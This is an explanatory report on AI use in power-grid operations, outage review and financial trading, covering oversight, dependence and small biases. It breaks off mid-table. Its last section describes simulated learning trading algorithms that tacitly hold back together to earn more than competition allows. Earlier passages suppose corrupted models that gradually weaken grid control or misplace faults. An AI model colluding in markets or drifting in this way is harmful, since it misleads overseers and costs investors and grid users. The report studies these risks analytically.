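# AI in critical infrastructure: reliance on it in trading, power grids and lawmaking, and the harm that small biases could do

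## What critical infrastructure is and how AI takes part in running it

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or government. It includes power grids, waterworks, hospitals, air traffic control, telephone networks and financial markets. Lawmaking is a less obvious example, but a legislature that passed badly flawed laws, or could pass none, would do comparable harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps run several of these systems. It forecasts quantities, proposes actions and sometimes carries them out, and it has begun to read and draft text. Organisations that use AI may gradually lose the ability to work without it, and errors too small to notice individually may add up to serious harm.

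### A forecast and the decision that rested on it

In December 2022, a severe winter storm named Elliott was approaching the area served by PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity market for a large part of the eastern United States. PJM's staff had to decide how much generating capacity to have ready for 23 December. Grids store little electricity and some power stations need many hours to start, so the staff had to rely on a forecast of demand. The forecast was 126,968 megawatts (MW), according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023), and PJM called up more than 155,750 MW. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), demand peaked that evening at 136,010 MW, about 9,000 MW (7%) above the forecast.

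The margin of nearly 29,000 MW would have covered that error three times over. Power station failures were a bigger problem. From about two in the afternoon, stations were tripping or failing to start at a rate of about 1,800 MW an hour, mostly with little or no warning to PJM. PJM resorted to emergency procedures and kept its customers supplied.

This one decision illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A *recommendation* is an AI output (a forecast, a ranking, a proposed action or a draft text) that a person or another program may adopt. PJM's forecast played that role, whether a learned model or an older statistical method produced it. *Reliance* means letting such an output shape a decision, which is ordinary and usually sensible. *Dependence* is stronger and means being unable to do the task adequately, in the time available, without the AI system. PJM's engineers complete one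 of their analyses before the day-ahead market closes at eleven in the morning. If they could produce a usable forecast by other means by then, they would be relying on their software without depending on it.

Those other means are the *fallback*, the method an organisation uses when the AI system is unavailable or distrusted. A fallback can decay through *deskilling*, in which people lose the ability to do a task by hand after a machine takes it over. The United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The guidance lists deskilling as a risk but does not measure it, and most experiments on deskilling come from other fields.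 Dependence on a particular product also varies with *substitutability*, how quickly and cheaply an organisation can replace one supplier or model with another. Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, told S&P Global that it uses load-forecasting systems from two outside companies as well as its own, which should make any one of them easier to drop.

The 136,010 MW is *ground truth*, the outcome observed later that anyone can check a recommendation against. Ground truth for a demand forecast is available within a day or so, but there may never be any for a draft clause in a bill.

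One evening is not enough to tell whether PJM's 7% miss was bias or noise. *Noise* is error that varies from case to case and averages out when the cases are independent. *Bias* here means error that tends in the same direction over many cases, whatever its cause, and does not imply prejudice. Southwest Power Pool had a 9% error in the same storm, and its spokesperson's explanations to S&P Global show how the two can mix. The operator had too little past data on extreme wind chill to work out how it affects demand, which could push forecasts in the same direction in the next such storm. Its models may also have lowered their forecasts because of snow and ice that never came, which looks more like noise. The Texas grid operator found that the cold was more severe and arrived faster than the national weather models had forecast. Grid operators that fed those models into their own software would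 have tended to make *correlated errors*, which are errors that tend to occur together in different systems or organisations.

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. PJM's planners did not obviously show it, since they planned conservatively because of the weather. A planner would have shown it by keeping to the usual margin despite a storm warning because the screen showed 127,000 MW. PJM made a more serious misjudgement about a different input. It believed the availability data that power station owners had submitted, which turned out to be far too optimistic.

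### Three kinds of AI

For decades, infrastructure operators have used models to predict quantities such as electricity demand. In the 1990s, engineers at Southern Methodist University built a demand forecaster for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body of the American power industry. It used neural networks, layered mathematical functions whose weights are adjusted in training to fit past data. Separate groups of networks handled the weekly, daily and hourly trends in how demand varied with weather, and the program merged their results into one forecast. It trained on a utility's past hourly demand and weather records, then needed only the previous day's figures and an hourly weather forecast. EPRI's *Hourly load forecasting using artificial neural networks* reports errors of 2 to 4% on forecasts up to 168 hours ahead, from software that ran on a personal computer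 under MS-DOS. Twenty utilities had installed it. Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam (1998), in *ANNSTLF*, put the number at 35 across the United States and Canada.

Current tools are similar. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, has two machine-learning forecasters, one for the charge held in grid batteries and one for the consumption of large flexible customers. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), they average the results of several models, update every hour and predict up to 168 hours ahead, the same one-week range as the MS-DOS program. A separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some kinds of extreme weather.

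Other software chooses an action. An optimiser searches for the one that best meets a stated goal within stated limits. PJM's day-ahead market uses this method to decide which generators will run, minimising the cost of meeting demand within the physical limits of the transmission lines. Such calculations are also long established. Their characteristic weakness is that a wrong input yields an answer that is optimal for the data but not for the real system. ERCOT traced most of the price anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous data going into its dispatch program. Under the rule-based checks it was still using in August 2025, some of these problems could go undetected for more than six months.

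A learned policy does the same job using a rule for choosing actions, acquired by trial and error, instead of solving a stated problem afresh each time. The training method, called reinforcement learning, rewards good results and penalizes bad ones. ERCOT names many possible uses for reinforcement learning in the power industry, including scheduling batteries and restoring supply after a blackout, but the tools it describes as already deployed or in development are for forecasting and detecting anomalies.

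Language models are the newest of these systems. They learn from very large amounts of text and write text in response to requests, and their use spread after the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Two of their properties matter for infrastructure. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and the models sometimes produce plausible statements that are false. Because of these false statements, CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Developers also use language models to steer AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions on their own. An agent therefore belongs with the software that chooses actions, even though it works in text.

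### Four degrees of authority

How much an AI system can affect the world depends more on what happens to its output than on the type of system. At the lowest level of autonomy, the system displays information, such as a forecast or an alert, and a person decides what to do. At the next level, it recommends a particular action, such as taking a generator out of service for repair, and a person must approve the action before it happens. At the third level, it acts unless a person objects. For example, a program might send new settings to a pumping station after two minutes if the operator has not cancelled them. At the highest level, it acts on its own, and people learn of the action afterwards or not at all.

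Any kind can occur with any degree of authority. A demand forecast on a screen only informs operators, but the same forecast has much more authority when it feeds directly into a program that starts power stations. CISA makes a coarser distinction between passive systems, whose recommendations can go through an organisation's normal procedure for approving changes, and active systems, which directly influence control. It urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

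The table below sorts typical uses of AI described by CISA, some established and some only potential, by their place in an industrial site. The uses are general enough to apply to a water treatment plant as well as a power station. The degree of authority is based on how CISA describes each use.

| Place in the site | Example of use | Kind of AI | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers on the equipment | Balancing load, keeping a machine in a safe state | Predictive model | Can act alone |
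| Control room for one process | Alerting operators to early signs of a fault | Predictive model | Informs |
| Supervision of the whole site | Forecasting which equipment needs maintenance | Predictive model | Informs or recommends |
| Supervision of the whole site | Suggesting operating decisions | Mostly predictive models | Recommends |
| Business network | Improving office and engineering workflows | Language models and agents | Varies with the task |

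Letting an AI system act instead of only recommend removes the need for a person's approval, but in practice that approval may change very little. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and the operator refuses 10. Even if all 10 refusals are of wrong recommendations, 20 wrong actions go ahead. If the refusals are random, the operator stops 0.3 of an error on average, and the result is almost exactly what the software would have done by itself. Whenever operators refuse a smaller share of recommendations than the share that is wrong, some errors get through, however good the operators' judgement.

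Operators can accept nearly all of the software's recommendations and still be checking them properly, though. If the software errs once in 1,000 cases and the operator catches that error, the acceptance rate is 99.9% and the oversight is perfect. The share of wrong recommendations that people reject is a better measure of oversight, but it is much harder to obtain because someone has to determine the right answer in each case. Human approval also has some value even where it rarely changes the outcome, because a person can stop a system that is clearly malfunctioning and someone can be held responsible.

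To judge when to reject an AI system's output, an operator needs time and some information from a source other than that system. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. These checks should catch large errors but are a weak defence against small biases. EPRI's forecaster showed errors of 2 to 4% in normal use, so an operator looking at any one day's figure would have no reason to reject a demand forecast that runs 1% low every day.

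An AI tool can also gain authority without anyone deciding to give it more. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* argues that operators grow used to a tool's recommendations until the tool is in effect making the decisions, and that organisations seldom document the change. The article is an opinion piece and offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible. A procedure manual that still requires a signature would not show the change.

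### Where use is still slight

AI has a long history in forecasting, but it does not run most infrastructure. In August 2025 ERCOT called its own adoption of AI slow, partly because engineers find it hard to see why a complex model gives a particular answer. Its data was also incomplete and scattered, few of its staff had training in machine learning, and security rules limited its use of cloud computing. Language models appeared in its review only as a potential aid for searching technical documents or advising operators in an emergency.

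*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed federal agency reports and other literature on American finance, energy and water. As of October 2024, it found no explicit example of generative AI, which includes language models, in operational technology. Use of older AI methods there was fairly limited, in part because operators feared causing errors in critical equipment. California's grid operator has since set out to apply generative AI to its outage reports. In December 2025, CISA still described the usual division as predictive models in operations and language models in the business offices.

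There is much less evidence of AI use outside energy and finance. For water, the sources that Crichton and colleagues examined gave no current or near-term example of AI in either office computing or plant control. One prototype in that literature, an irrigation system, had been developed with real-world data but never tested in the field. HSToday says that emergency call centres rely on AI to sort incoming reports and that transport systems use it to coordinate traffic, but it names no centre or city. Crichton and colleagues also warn that agency reports often don't make clear which type of AI an operator means, or whether it is in use or only being considered, and that nobody knows how many of the thousands of organisations in these sectors use AI. These findings were between ten months and two years old by October 2026, and language models have been changing fast, so they are better evidence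 of a slow start than of present use.

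## AI in balancing the electricity grid

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match at every moment because the wires store no energy. Most power stations contain heavy rotating machines that turn in step with one another. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Britain. When customers draw more power than the stations produce, the extra energy comes from the machines' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, protective switches start to disconnect customers. Generators may also shut down to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

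When a grid with S megawatts of running generators loses P megawatts of supply, its frequency at first falls by f₀P/(2HS) hertz per second. Here f₀ is the normal frequency, and H is the number of seconds for which the rotating machines could supply all S megawatts from their stored energy alone. For example, if a 60-hertz, 100,000 MW grid with an H of 4 seconds loses a 1,000 MW power station, the frequency falls by 0.075 hertz per second. With no response, it would take less than seven seconds to reach 59.5 hertz, roughly the level at which North American grids start cutting off customers automatically. People can't react that quickly, so automatic controls on generators and batteries respond first. Control-room staff make sure in advance that those controls have enough spare power to draw on, and most uses of AI on the grid are part of this preparation.

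### One day of operation

Grid operators forecast demand and wind and solar output for each hour, starting at least a day ahead. This is the oldest use of AI on the grid. According to *Why generative AI is good for grids* (Paul, 2026), the industry mainly uses recurrent neural networks, which process past values in order and carry forward a summary of them. These networks do well when tomorrow resembles the past and less well in extreme events that their training data did not include. Rooftop solar panels make forecasting harder because a passing cloud looks to the grid operator like a jump in demand. Data centres also make it harder. Their consumption follows their computing work rather than the weather or the time of day, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory assessment of AI in transmission and distribution.

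Staff can overrule a forecast by editing it or by scheduling more capacity than it calls for, as PJM did before winter storm Elliott. Stewart and colleagues warn that if edited forecasts go back into the training data, they will bias later predictions for similar conditions. A forecast that is too high wastes money on power stations that did not need to run, while one that is too low reduces reserves and can leave the grid short of power.

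An optimiser like PJM's then works out the day-ahead schedule from the forecast and the prices that owners have offered. The optimiser need not use machine learning, but AI can affect both of its inputs. Battery owners, for example, can use bidding software that decides when to charge and when to sell based on predicted prices. Batteries are no longer a minor part of the supply. *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025) reports that California added 4,260 MW of them in the first eleven months of 2025. Stewart and colleagues list two dangers in bidding software: its bids may not suit the grid's need for reliability, and too many owners may follow similar strategies. Grid operators who distrust the schedule can order extra stations to run, but they have to do so early because slow-starting stations cannot help if a mistake is discovered late.

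Reserves are capacity kept ready in case the forecast is wrong or a large station or line fails. Staff can arrange more if they think the reserve is too small, and they have to cut off customers if it runs out. AI influences reserves mostly through the forecast, but the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) is also exploring a more direct use. CAISO runs most of California's grid and, under the name RC West, is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, so it oversees neighbouring grid operators and can give them orders. It is testing models, trained in advance on many kinds of time series, to forecast how much spare capacity each grid in this region will have. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes that work as early and says CAISO is comparing the models with classical methods before drawing conclusions. In 2025 the region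 had six alerts of the most serious grade, which means a grid operator is cutting off customers or is about to.

During the day, dispatch software recalculates every few minutes how much each station should produce and sends instructions. Faster automatic controls correct the small imbalances in between. Operators also monitor contingency analysis, which simulates what would happen if a particular line or generator failed now. CAISO's February briefing, *RC West Oversight Committee Public Session* (2026), reports that every run simulates more than 10,000 such failures. In a typical run in 2025, the software could not find a solution for one to four of them. These simulations use the physics of the network rather than a learned model. A mistake at this stage can overload a line within minutes or, as ERCOT found with bad input data, distort prices for months.

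### When operators step in

Under procedures described in the same briefing and due to take effect in February 2026, RC West's operators must take preliminary measures, short of cutting off customers, if they cannot show within 15 minutes that a warning from this software is false. After 30 minutes they must declare that the grid is in an insecure state. The burden of proof is therefore on the person who doubts the software. That is reasonable for a physical simulation whose weaknesses engineers know well, and the procedures include instructions for filtering out nuisance voltage alarms caused by a known data problem. Applying the same rule to a learned model would be a much bigger step, since an operator might have no way to refute its output in 15 minutes.

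Operators still made the consequential decisions in the summer of 2026. The August edition of CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee Public Session* (2026) lists five interventions between June and early August. Three were responses to wildfires, and in two of those, one in Nevada and one in the Northwest, RC West had customers cut off to relieve overloaded lines. The other two came from the simulations. RC West limited the output of SunZia, a large new wind project in New Mexico, to 1,064 MW because of doubts about how the software modelled an automatic protection scheme. Later that month it declared an insecure state in New Mexico because the simulations could not solve some contingencies there. A missing solution can result from bad data or from a grid close to collapse, and operators have to act before they know which is the cause.

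### California's outage-review system

The best-documented use of language models in grid operations concerns maintenance. Before the owner of a line or generator takes it out of service, the grid operator has to review the owner's request. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of its project, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare this work to airport security, where staff check every entry because even one error can have serious consequences. The details of each request feed into market operations and reliability studies, so a request that names the wrong equipment or hours makes those studies inaccurate.

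CAISO began testing a tool called Genie with its supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI), in 2025. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described this as the first time an American grid operator was deploying AI to streamline its processes. Grid companies had used neural networks for forecasting since the 1990s, so the new part was the language model. In July 2025, Latitude Media reported that OATI had first met with more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked. It trained the models on past outages, operating procedures and CAISO's glossary, then wrote artificial test cases.

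At that point operators were testing four agents one at a time. One extracted keywords from requests, including the free-form notes engineers attach to them. Others searched for similar past outages or compiled nightly reports for the departments involved. An OATI vice-president told GovTech that the tool could flag a new request that did not match earlier ones for the same equipment. CAISO aimed to have the agents in its outage software by December. The first measure of success would be the time staff spent reviewing outages, but CAISO had not yet established how long a review took without the tool.

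According to Khuhro, the tool was in daily production use by the summer of 2026. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the tool's supplier, and the article summarises a panel at an engineering conference in Montreal where Gopakumar Gopinathan presented CAISO's work. The production claim and the figures below come from that write-up. CAISO's own account, written during the pilot, contains none of these figures. CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer, still called the project a pilot at the end of 2025. A conference programme for February 2026, DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, described the tool as still "being developed", so if Khuhro is right, the move to production was recent.

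RC West, whose region covers much of the West and not just California, receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day. About 3,000 outages are active at any time. A request may arrive 90 to 120 days ahead and goes through several rounds of review. Reviewing one day of outages takes about 40 hours of analysts' time across teams.

In the production version, a program called an orchestrator passes work and shared information between specialised agents:

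- A workflow agent analyses the next day's outages overnight. It checks how each request has been modelled and how it might affect the market, compares it with past outages, and flags anomalies in a report.
- An advisor agent answers questions about procedures and past outages. It first retrieves relevant documents and then writes an answer that cites them, a method that reduces false statements but does not eliminate them.
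- A "recon" agent monitors critical outages as conditions change and alerts staff to new problems.

Khuhro also mentions agents that combine these functions and are "autonomous" in the sense that an event or the orchestrator can start them without a request from a person. They do not approve outages. The system only informs or recommends, and reviewers can see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep the final authority.

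The nightly run covers more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, or about one second each. Khuhro reports that reviews take 40 hours, but he doesn't report how many hours the tool saves, which was the pilot's first measure of success. He also gives no figure for the problems that the tool misses. When an audience member asked about missed problems, the panel suggested comparing AI outputs with classical methods, validating each use separately, and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence.

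The value of that second line depends on how reviewers treat the requests that the tool has not flagged. Suppose that 5 of 500 requests contain a serious error, and the tool flags 30 requests, including 4 of those 5. The remaining error is among the 470 unflagged requests. Reviewers who check all 470 as carefully as before will probably find it, but they will save little time. If they skim them, they will probably miss it too. The tool saves time mostly by letting reviewers skim, so it is hard to save that time without a greater risk of missing errors.

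### Control-room tools still in trial or research

Most other proposals for the control room are further from use. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, whose work Khuhro also describes, has designed language-model agents that leave power-flow calculations to a conventional solver. The agents look for overloaded lines or abnormal voltages in the results, identify a remedy, and rerun the contingency analysis with that remedy in place. The design responds to specific faults in the models, which, for example, refer to categories of data that do not exist and sometimes write a query in the wrong language despite instructions. Stale data would also be dangerous, since an agent could give a sensible answer about the grid as it was ten minutes earlier. EPRI is working with utilities on whether language models can safely handle operational data and alarms, including on a utility's own computers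 with no outside connection.

Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, have studied generative models that help grid operators make decisions. Paul hopes that such models will simulate thousands of ways to restore power after a failure. He recommends trying them first on microgrids, small local networks that can run separately from the main grid, because a bad suggestion there would affect few people.

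The Genesis Mission, a federal research programme, announced 278 projects in July 2026, several of them on grid operations. POWER Magazine reported that nearly all are in a first phase meant to find out whether an approach works. The manufacturer Siemens Energy leads the project closest to control-room work, with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and a utility in Orlando. The project's software will suggest which switches to open or close to relieve congested lines and rank the options by risk, technical limits and operators' preferences. The team plans to test an open-source prototype against traditional methods, and operators would review every suggestion.

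At the Washington summit where officials announced the projects, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory argued that grid operators analyse only a few of the billions of situations they could face. He meant possible combinations of future demand, generation and weather, whereas the 10,000 contingencies in each of RC West's runs are failures starting from the grid's present state. His group trains models on voltages, power and frequency to estimate the result of each combination directly instead of solving the physics every time. He claims this is up to a thousand times faster.

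Planning departments may adopt such shortcuts before control rooms do. ThinkLabs AI (2026) tested a learned model of part of Southern California Edison's network for studying new customers' requests for power. An engineer normally spends about six hours on each project, but because of the backlog the analysis takes 30 to 35 days. The company says its system produces recommendations and an engineering report in under 90 seconds. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for a similar purpose.

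| System | Task | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network forecasts | Predicting demand and generation | In use |
| OATI's Genie at CAISO | Reviewing planned outages | In use, on the supplier's account |
| ThinkLabs AI at Southern California Edison | Studying requests for new connections | In trial on part of the network |
| CAISO's capacity-margin models | Forecasting spare capacity across the West | In research |
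| Pacific Northwest's agents | Checking and proposing operating actions | In research |
| Siemens Energy's switching adviser | Relieving congested lines | In research |
| Brookhaven's grid models | Estimating many future situations quickly | In research |

### What failures would cost

Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory ranked uses of AI by the harm that could follow if the AI went wrong. They took ten ways a machine-learning system can be corrupted from a list maintained by security specialists, and considered how each would affect outages, safety, equipment, privacy and cost. They also ranked the consequences of not using AI for some of the same tasks. The table gives their examples. The rankings are expert judgements rather than counts of real failures, and the laboratory cautions that the danger of a given use could vary with how a utility relies on it.

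| Use of AI | Harm if the AI goes wrong | Example of a failure | Harm from not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | False sensor readings lead staff to miss a repair | Low |
| Validating models and storing shared data | Moderate | Mislabelled data leads staff to accept a bad model | No ranking |
| Locating faults on lines | Moderate to high | The model gradually comes to misplace faults in a systematic way | High (for fault detection in general) |
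| Controlling the grid in real time without approval | Highest | Small, persistent changes in training weaken the system's ability to stabilise the grid | Moderate |

The two rankings support using AI to find faults more strongly than using it for autonomous control. Without AI, utilities may take longer to detect a fallen line, which can start a fire in dry country. Autonomous control has the greatest potential for harm, and the harm from delaying it is only moderate. The laboratory also ranks the harm from not using AI in outage management as moderate, but it uses "outage management" to mean restoring power after a failure, so this ranking has little bearing on CAISO's tool for planned maintenance.

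Several of the failures that Stewart and colleagues imagine are biases in the statistical sense. A corrupted forecasting model could flatten its predictions so that they no longer show extremes such as cold snaps. Outage management software could learn from dispatchers' repeated manual changes to give rural areas a lower priority, even if nobody intended it. For example, dispatchers might send crews to a town first on many separate nights, with a good reason each time.

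The assessment also separates tasks by what happens when the software is unavailable. A utility that loses its fault-locating tool can probably find the fault by hand, so it relies on the tool without depending on it. If it loses the whole outage-management system, customers may wait much longer for power, which brings the utility close to dependence. Stewart and colleagues warn that heavy reliance could lead staff to make fewer manual checks, leaving faults hidden until they become critical. New York's audit of AI use by utilities raised a similar concern about "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Uneven adoption might also cause problems, since a RAND study that the laboratory cites found that operators with AI assistance and those without it can make misaligned decisions.

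The laboratory recommends that utilities first run AI in "shadow mode", in which it makes suggestions alongside human decisions but has no effect on them. Utilities would then let it recommend actions, and finally let it act by itself in specific functions once it had met a clear standard, such as 99% of its recommendations proving correct. Whether that is strict enough depends on how many decisions the AI makes and how much harm each error could do. At 500 recommendations a night, a 1% error rate means five wrong ones, which would be tolerable for keyword searches but alarming for switching high-voltage lines. The laboratory also recommends that every system have a manual override and a conservative fallback that takes over when the AI's confidence is low, and that utilities keep training staff in the basic work.

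### Which decisions get checked by events

Operators can check AI's output against real outcomes sooner in grid balancing than in many other uses of AI. An imbalance shows up in the grid's frequency within seconds, and a utility can compare an hourly demand forecast with metered consumption 8,760 times a year. If it records the size and direction of each error, it can find out whether its model tends to underestimate demand. Stewart and colleagues recommend retraining or recalibrating a forecaster that begins to show such a bias.

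Outage approvals get no comparable test. A risky outage that reviewers approve looks like a good decision if nothing else breaks that day, and when they refuse a harmless request, nobody learns that the work could have gone ahead safely. RC West's region has 700 requests a day, or about 255,000 a year. Suppose, using invented rates, that reviewers wrongly approve 1% of them, and that one wrong approval in 1,000 coincides with another failure and so leads to visible trouble. There would be more than 2,500 wrong approvals a year but only two or three incidents. Real networks have spare capacity to survive single mistakes, so most mistakes cause no visible trouble.

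Some parts of the process are easier to check. RC West tracks the accuracy of its day-ahead contingency analysis, and a reviewer can look up whether a request named the right equipment. For the judgement itself, the best substitute for ground truth may be to have experienced staff review a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's output. The sample has to include requests the tool did not flag, because its misses would be among them.

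Long-range planning is even harder. CAISO's 2024–2025 transmission plan calls for 31 upgrades at an estimated cost of $4.8 billion, according to Mainzer, and is based partly on forecasts of demand from data centres and electric vehicles. By the time planners learn whether those forecasts were right, years from now, the model that produced them will probably have been replaced. The plan will also have affected demand, because companies build data centres where they can get power. Before relying on a fast learned model, planners can compare it with a slower physical simulation to check that it calculates power flows correctly for a given level of demand, but this does not test whether that demand will appear.

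## AI in financial trading

Trading records are much more complete than outage reviews. Exchanges log the price, size and time of every trade, and an investor can see within a day what an order cost. But these records can't show what the investor would have paid if the software on either side of the trade had behaved slightly differently. Even small differences matter, because companies and governments raise money in these markets and pension funds invest people's savings in them.

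### From research to a completed trade

Suppose a pension fund's manager buys a million shares of a company at about $50 each. The purchase begins with a signal, a prediction that these shares will do better than others. Quantitative funds have long produced signals with statistical models of past prices and company accounts. Software can now also process huge amounts of text, images and audio, according to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the European Union body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. A language model could, for instance, read thousands of company reports and list those that mention trouble with a supplier. Citing work by the EU's securities regulator, Cecchetti and colleagues note that asset managers in Europe use AI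 mainly to help people make investment decisions.

The manager then chooses how much to buy, often with an optimiser that weighs predicted returns against risk and trading costs. The optimiser can turn a small error in those predictions into a large position. If two companies are nearly identical and the signal overestimates the return of one by a tenth of a percentage point, the optimiser may choose a portfolio that holds mostly that one.

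Before the order leaves the firm, software checks it against fixed limits on size, price and the fund's total holding in one company. These limits will stop a mistyped order for a hundred million shares, but not an order that is 2% too large, because it looks like any other order.

A fund that bought a million shares at once would push the price up, so an execution algorithm splits the order into perhaps thousands of smaller ones and spreads them over hours or days. Buying more slowly moves the price less but increases the risk that it will rise for other reasons before the order is complete. The usual measure of success is the gap between the price when the fund's manager decided to buy and the average price paid. If the shares stood at $50.00 and the fund paid $50.05 on average, the gap cost it $50,000, or 0.1% of the order's value.

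The firm on the other side of a trade is often a market maker, which continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. It earns the difference, called the spread. Its main risk is trading with someone who knows more than it does, so its software widens the spread or shifts both prices when incoming orders suggest that a trader has new information.

Trading software acts more independently the closer an order gets to the market. People can debate a research signal for weeks, but they can't approve thousands of small orders one at a time.

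Most of this automation predates the current interest in AI. Traditional trading algorithms follow fixed, human-written rules, such as buying an equal amount every five minutes, and an engineer can predict what they will do. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) contrasts them with algorithms trained by reinforcement learning, which adjust their own strategy as they trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift in authority from algorithms that carry out human decisions to newer ones, including agents built on language models, that make the decisions themselves.

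### How much authority firms give to AI

The newest official figures are for Britain, where in October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The 2024 survey found 75%, but the regulators warn that the two surveys used different samples and questions.

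Only 105 firms answered the detailed questions about AI agents. Among these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report several levels of authority:

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

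News coverage has focused on the 2%, which is about two firms and doesn't measure the share of AI uses that run without a person. The 46% matters as much, because an agent acting within predefined rules may also act without anyone approving the particular action. Those rules could be very tight or very loose.

No more than 9% of firms expected to use AI agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. This figure doesn't measure how much trading is automated, because many respondents are banks and insurers for which trading is a minor activity, and a conventional execution algorithm is not an AI agent. An earlier edition of the survey asked about trading more broadly and found that 11% of firms used AI for algorithmic trading, according to Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*. These percentages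 also count every firm equally, whatever its size. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the systems reported and 62% of those that firms rated most important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), so a few large firms could quickly change how much the sector uses agents.

For now the large firms seem cautious too. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), cites a Financial Times report from November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. A firm that doesn't let AI choose what to buy can still use machine-learning software to time its orders. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) lists back-office functions as four of the five most common uses of AI in finance worldwide.

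### An order type with a learned waiting time

One of the best-documented machine-learning models in trading controls a delay of a few thousandths of a second on the American exchange Nasdaq. The delay applies to the Midpoint Extended Life Order, an order type that trades halfway between the best available buying and selling prices. Both parties must wait out the delay before their orders can match. This discourages very fast traders, who profit when the midpoint is momentarily out of date, and leaves longer-term investors to trade with one another.

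A short holding period lets the fast traders back in, while a long one makes some orders miss a chance to trade. According to Markets Media's *Nasdaq files for its first AI based order type*, Nasdaq cut the period to 10 milliseconds in 2020 after studying two years of use. Further analysis found that even shorter periods gave results as good or better, except when prices were unusually volatile. Nasdaq judged the results by mark-outs, which measure how the price moves just after a trade. If the price regularly falls after investors buy, they have been trading with someone better informed.

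No fixed holding period suited both calm and volatile markets, so Nasdaq proposed letting a machine-learning model vary the period. It applied in December 2022, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the change nearly nine months later in an order titled *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023). According to Nasdaq (2023), the model uses more than 140 factors to adjust holding periods in real time. Nasdaq called the result the first AI-powered order type on an exchange.

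The model has the highest degree of authority over one narrow setting, since nobody approves each adjustment. It can't choose which share to trade, whether to buy or sell, or at what price. If it went badly wrong, investors could use other kinds of order instead. A slight bias towards short waits would be harder to spot, because it would cost each user a tiny fraction of a cent per share. However, mark-outs provide ground truth for this, and an exchange can average them over a very large number of trades. A regulator also examined the design in public before it went live, which doesn't normally happen with an investment firm's own trading software.

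### Simulated traders that learn to hold back

When several traders use learning algorithms, they may all make more money than competition should allow, without anyone arranging it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested this in a simulated market based on economist Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model.

A few informed speculators trade repeatedly. In each period there is a new asset, and each speculator receives a private signal of its value. Everyone learns the actual value at the end of the period. "Noise traders" buy and sell at random, while information-insensitive investors ignore news and buy more when the price is low and less when it is high. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but can't tell them apart. It sets the price to limit both the gap between price and true value and the cost of holding unsold assets.

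Suppose, in a simplified version with two speculators and no noise, that an asset is worth $1.20 more than the market expects, and that every 1,000 shares the speculators buy raise its price by a fixed one cent.

| What the two speculators do | Shares each buys | Rise in price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 40,000 | $0.80 | $16,000 |
| Hold back together | 30,000 | $0.60 | $18,000 |
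| One holds back, the other doesn't | 30,000 and 45,000 | $0.75 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

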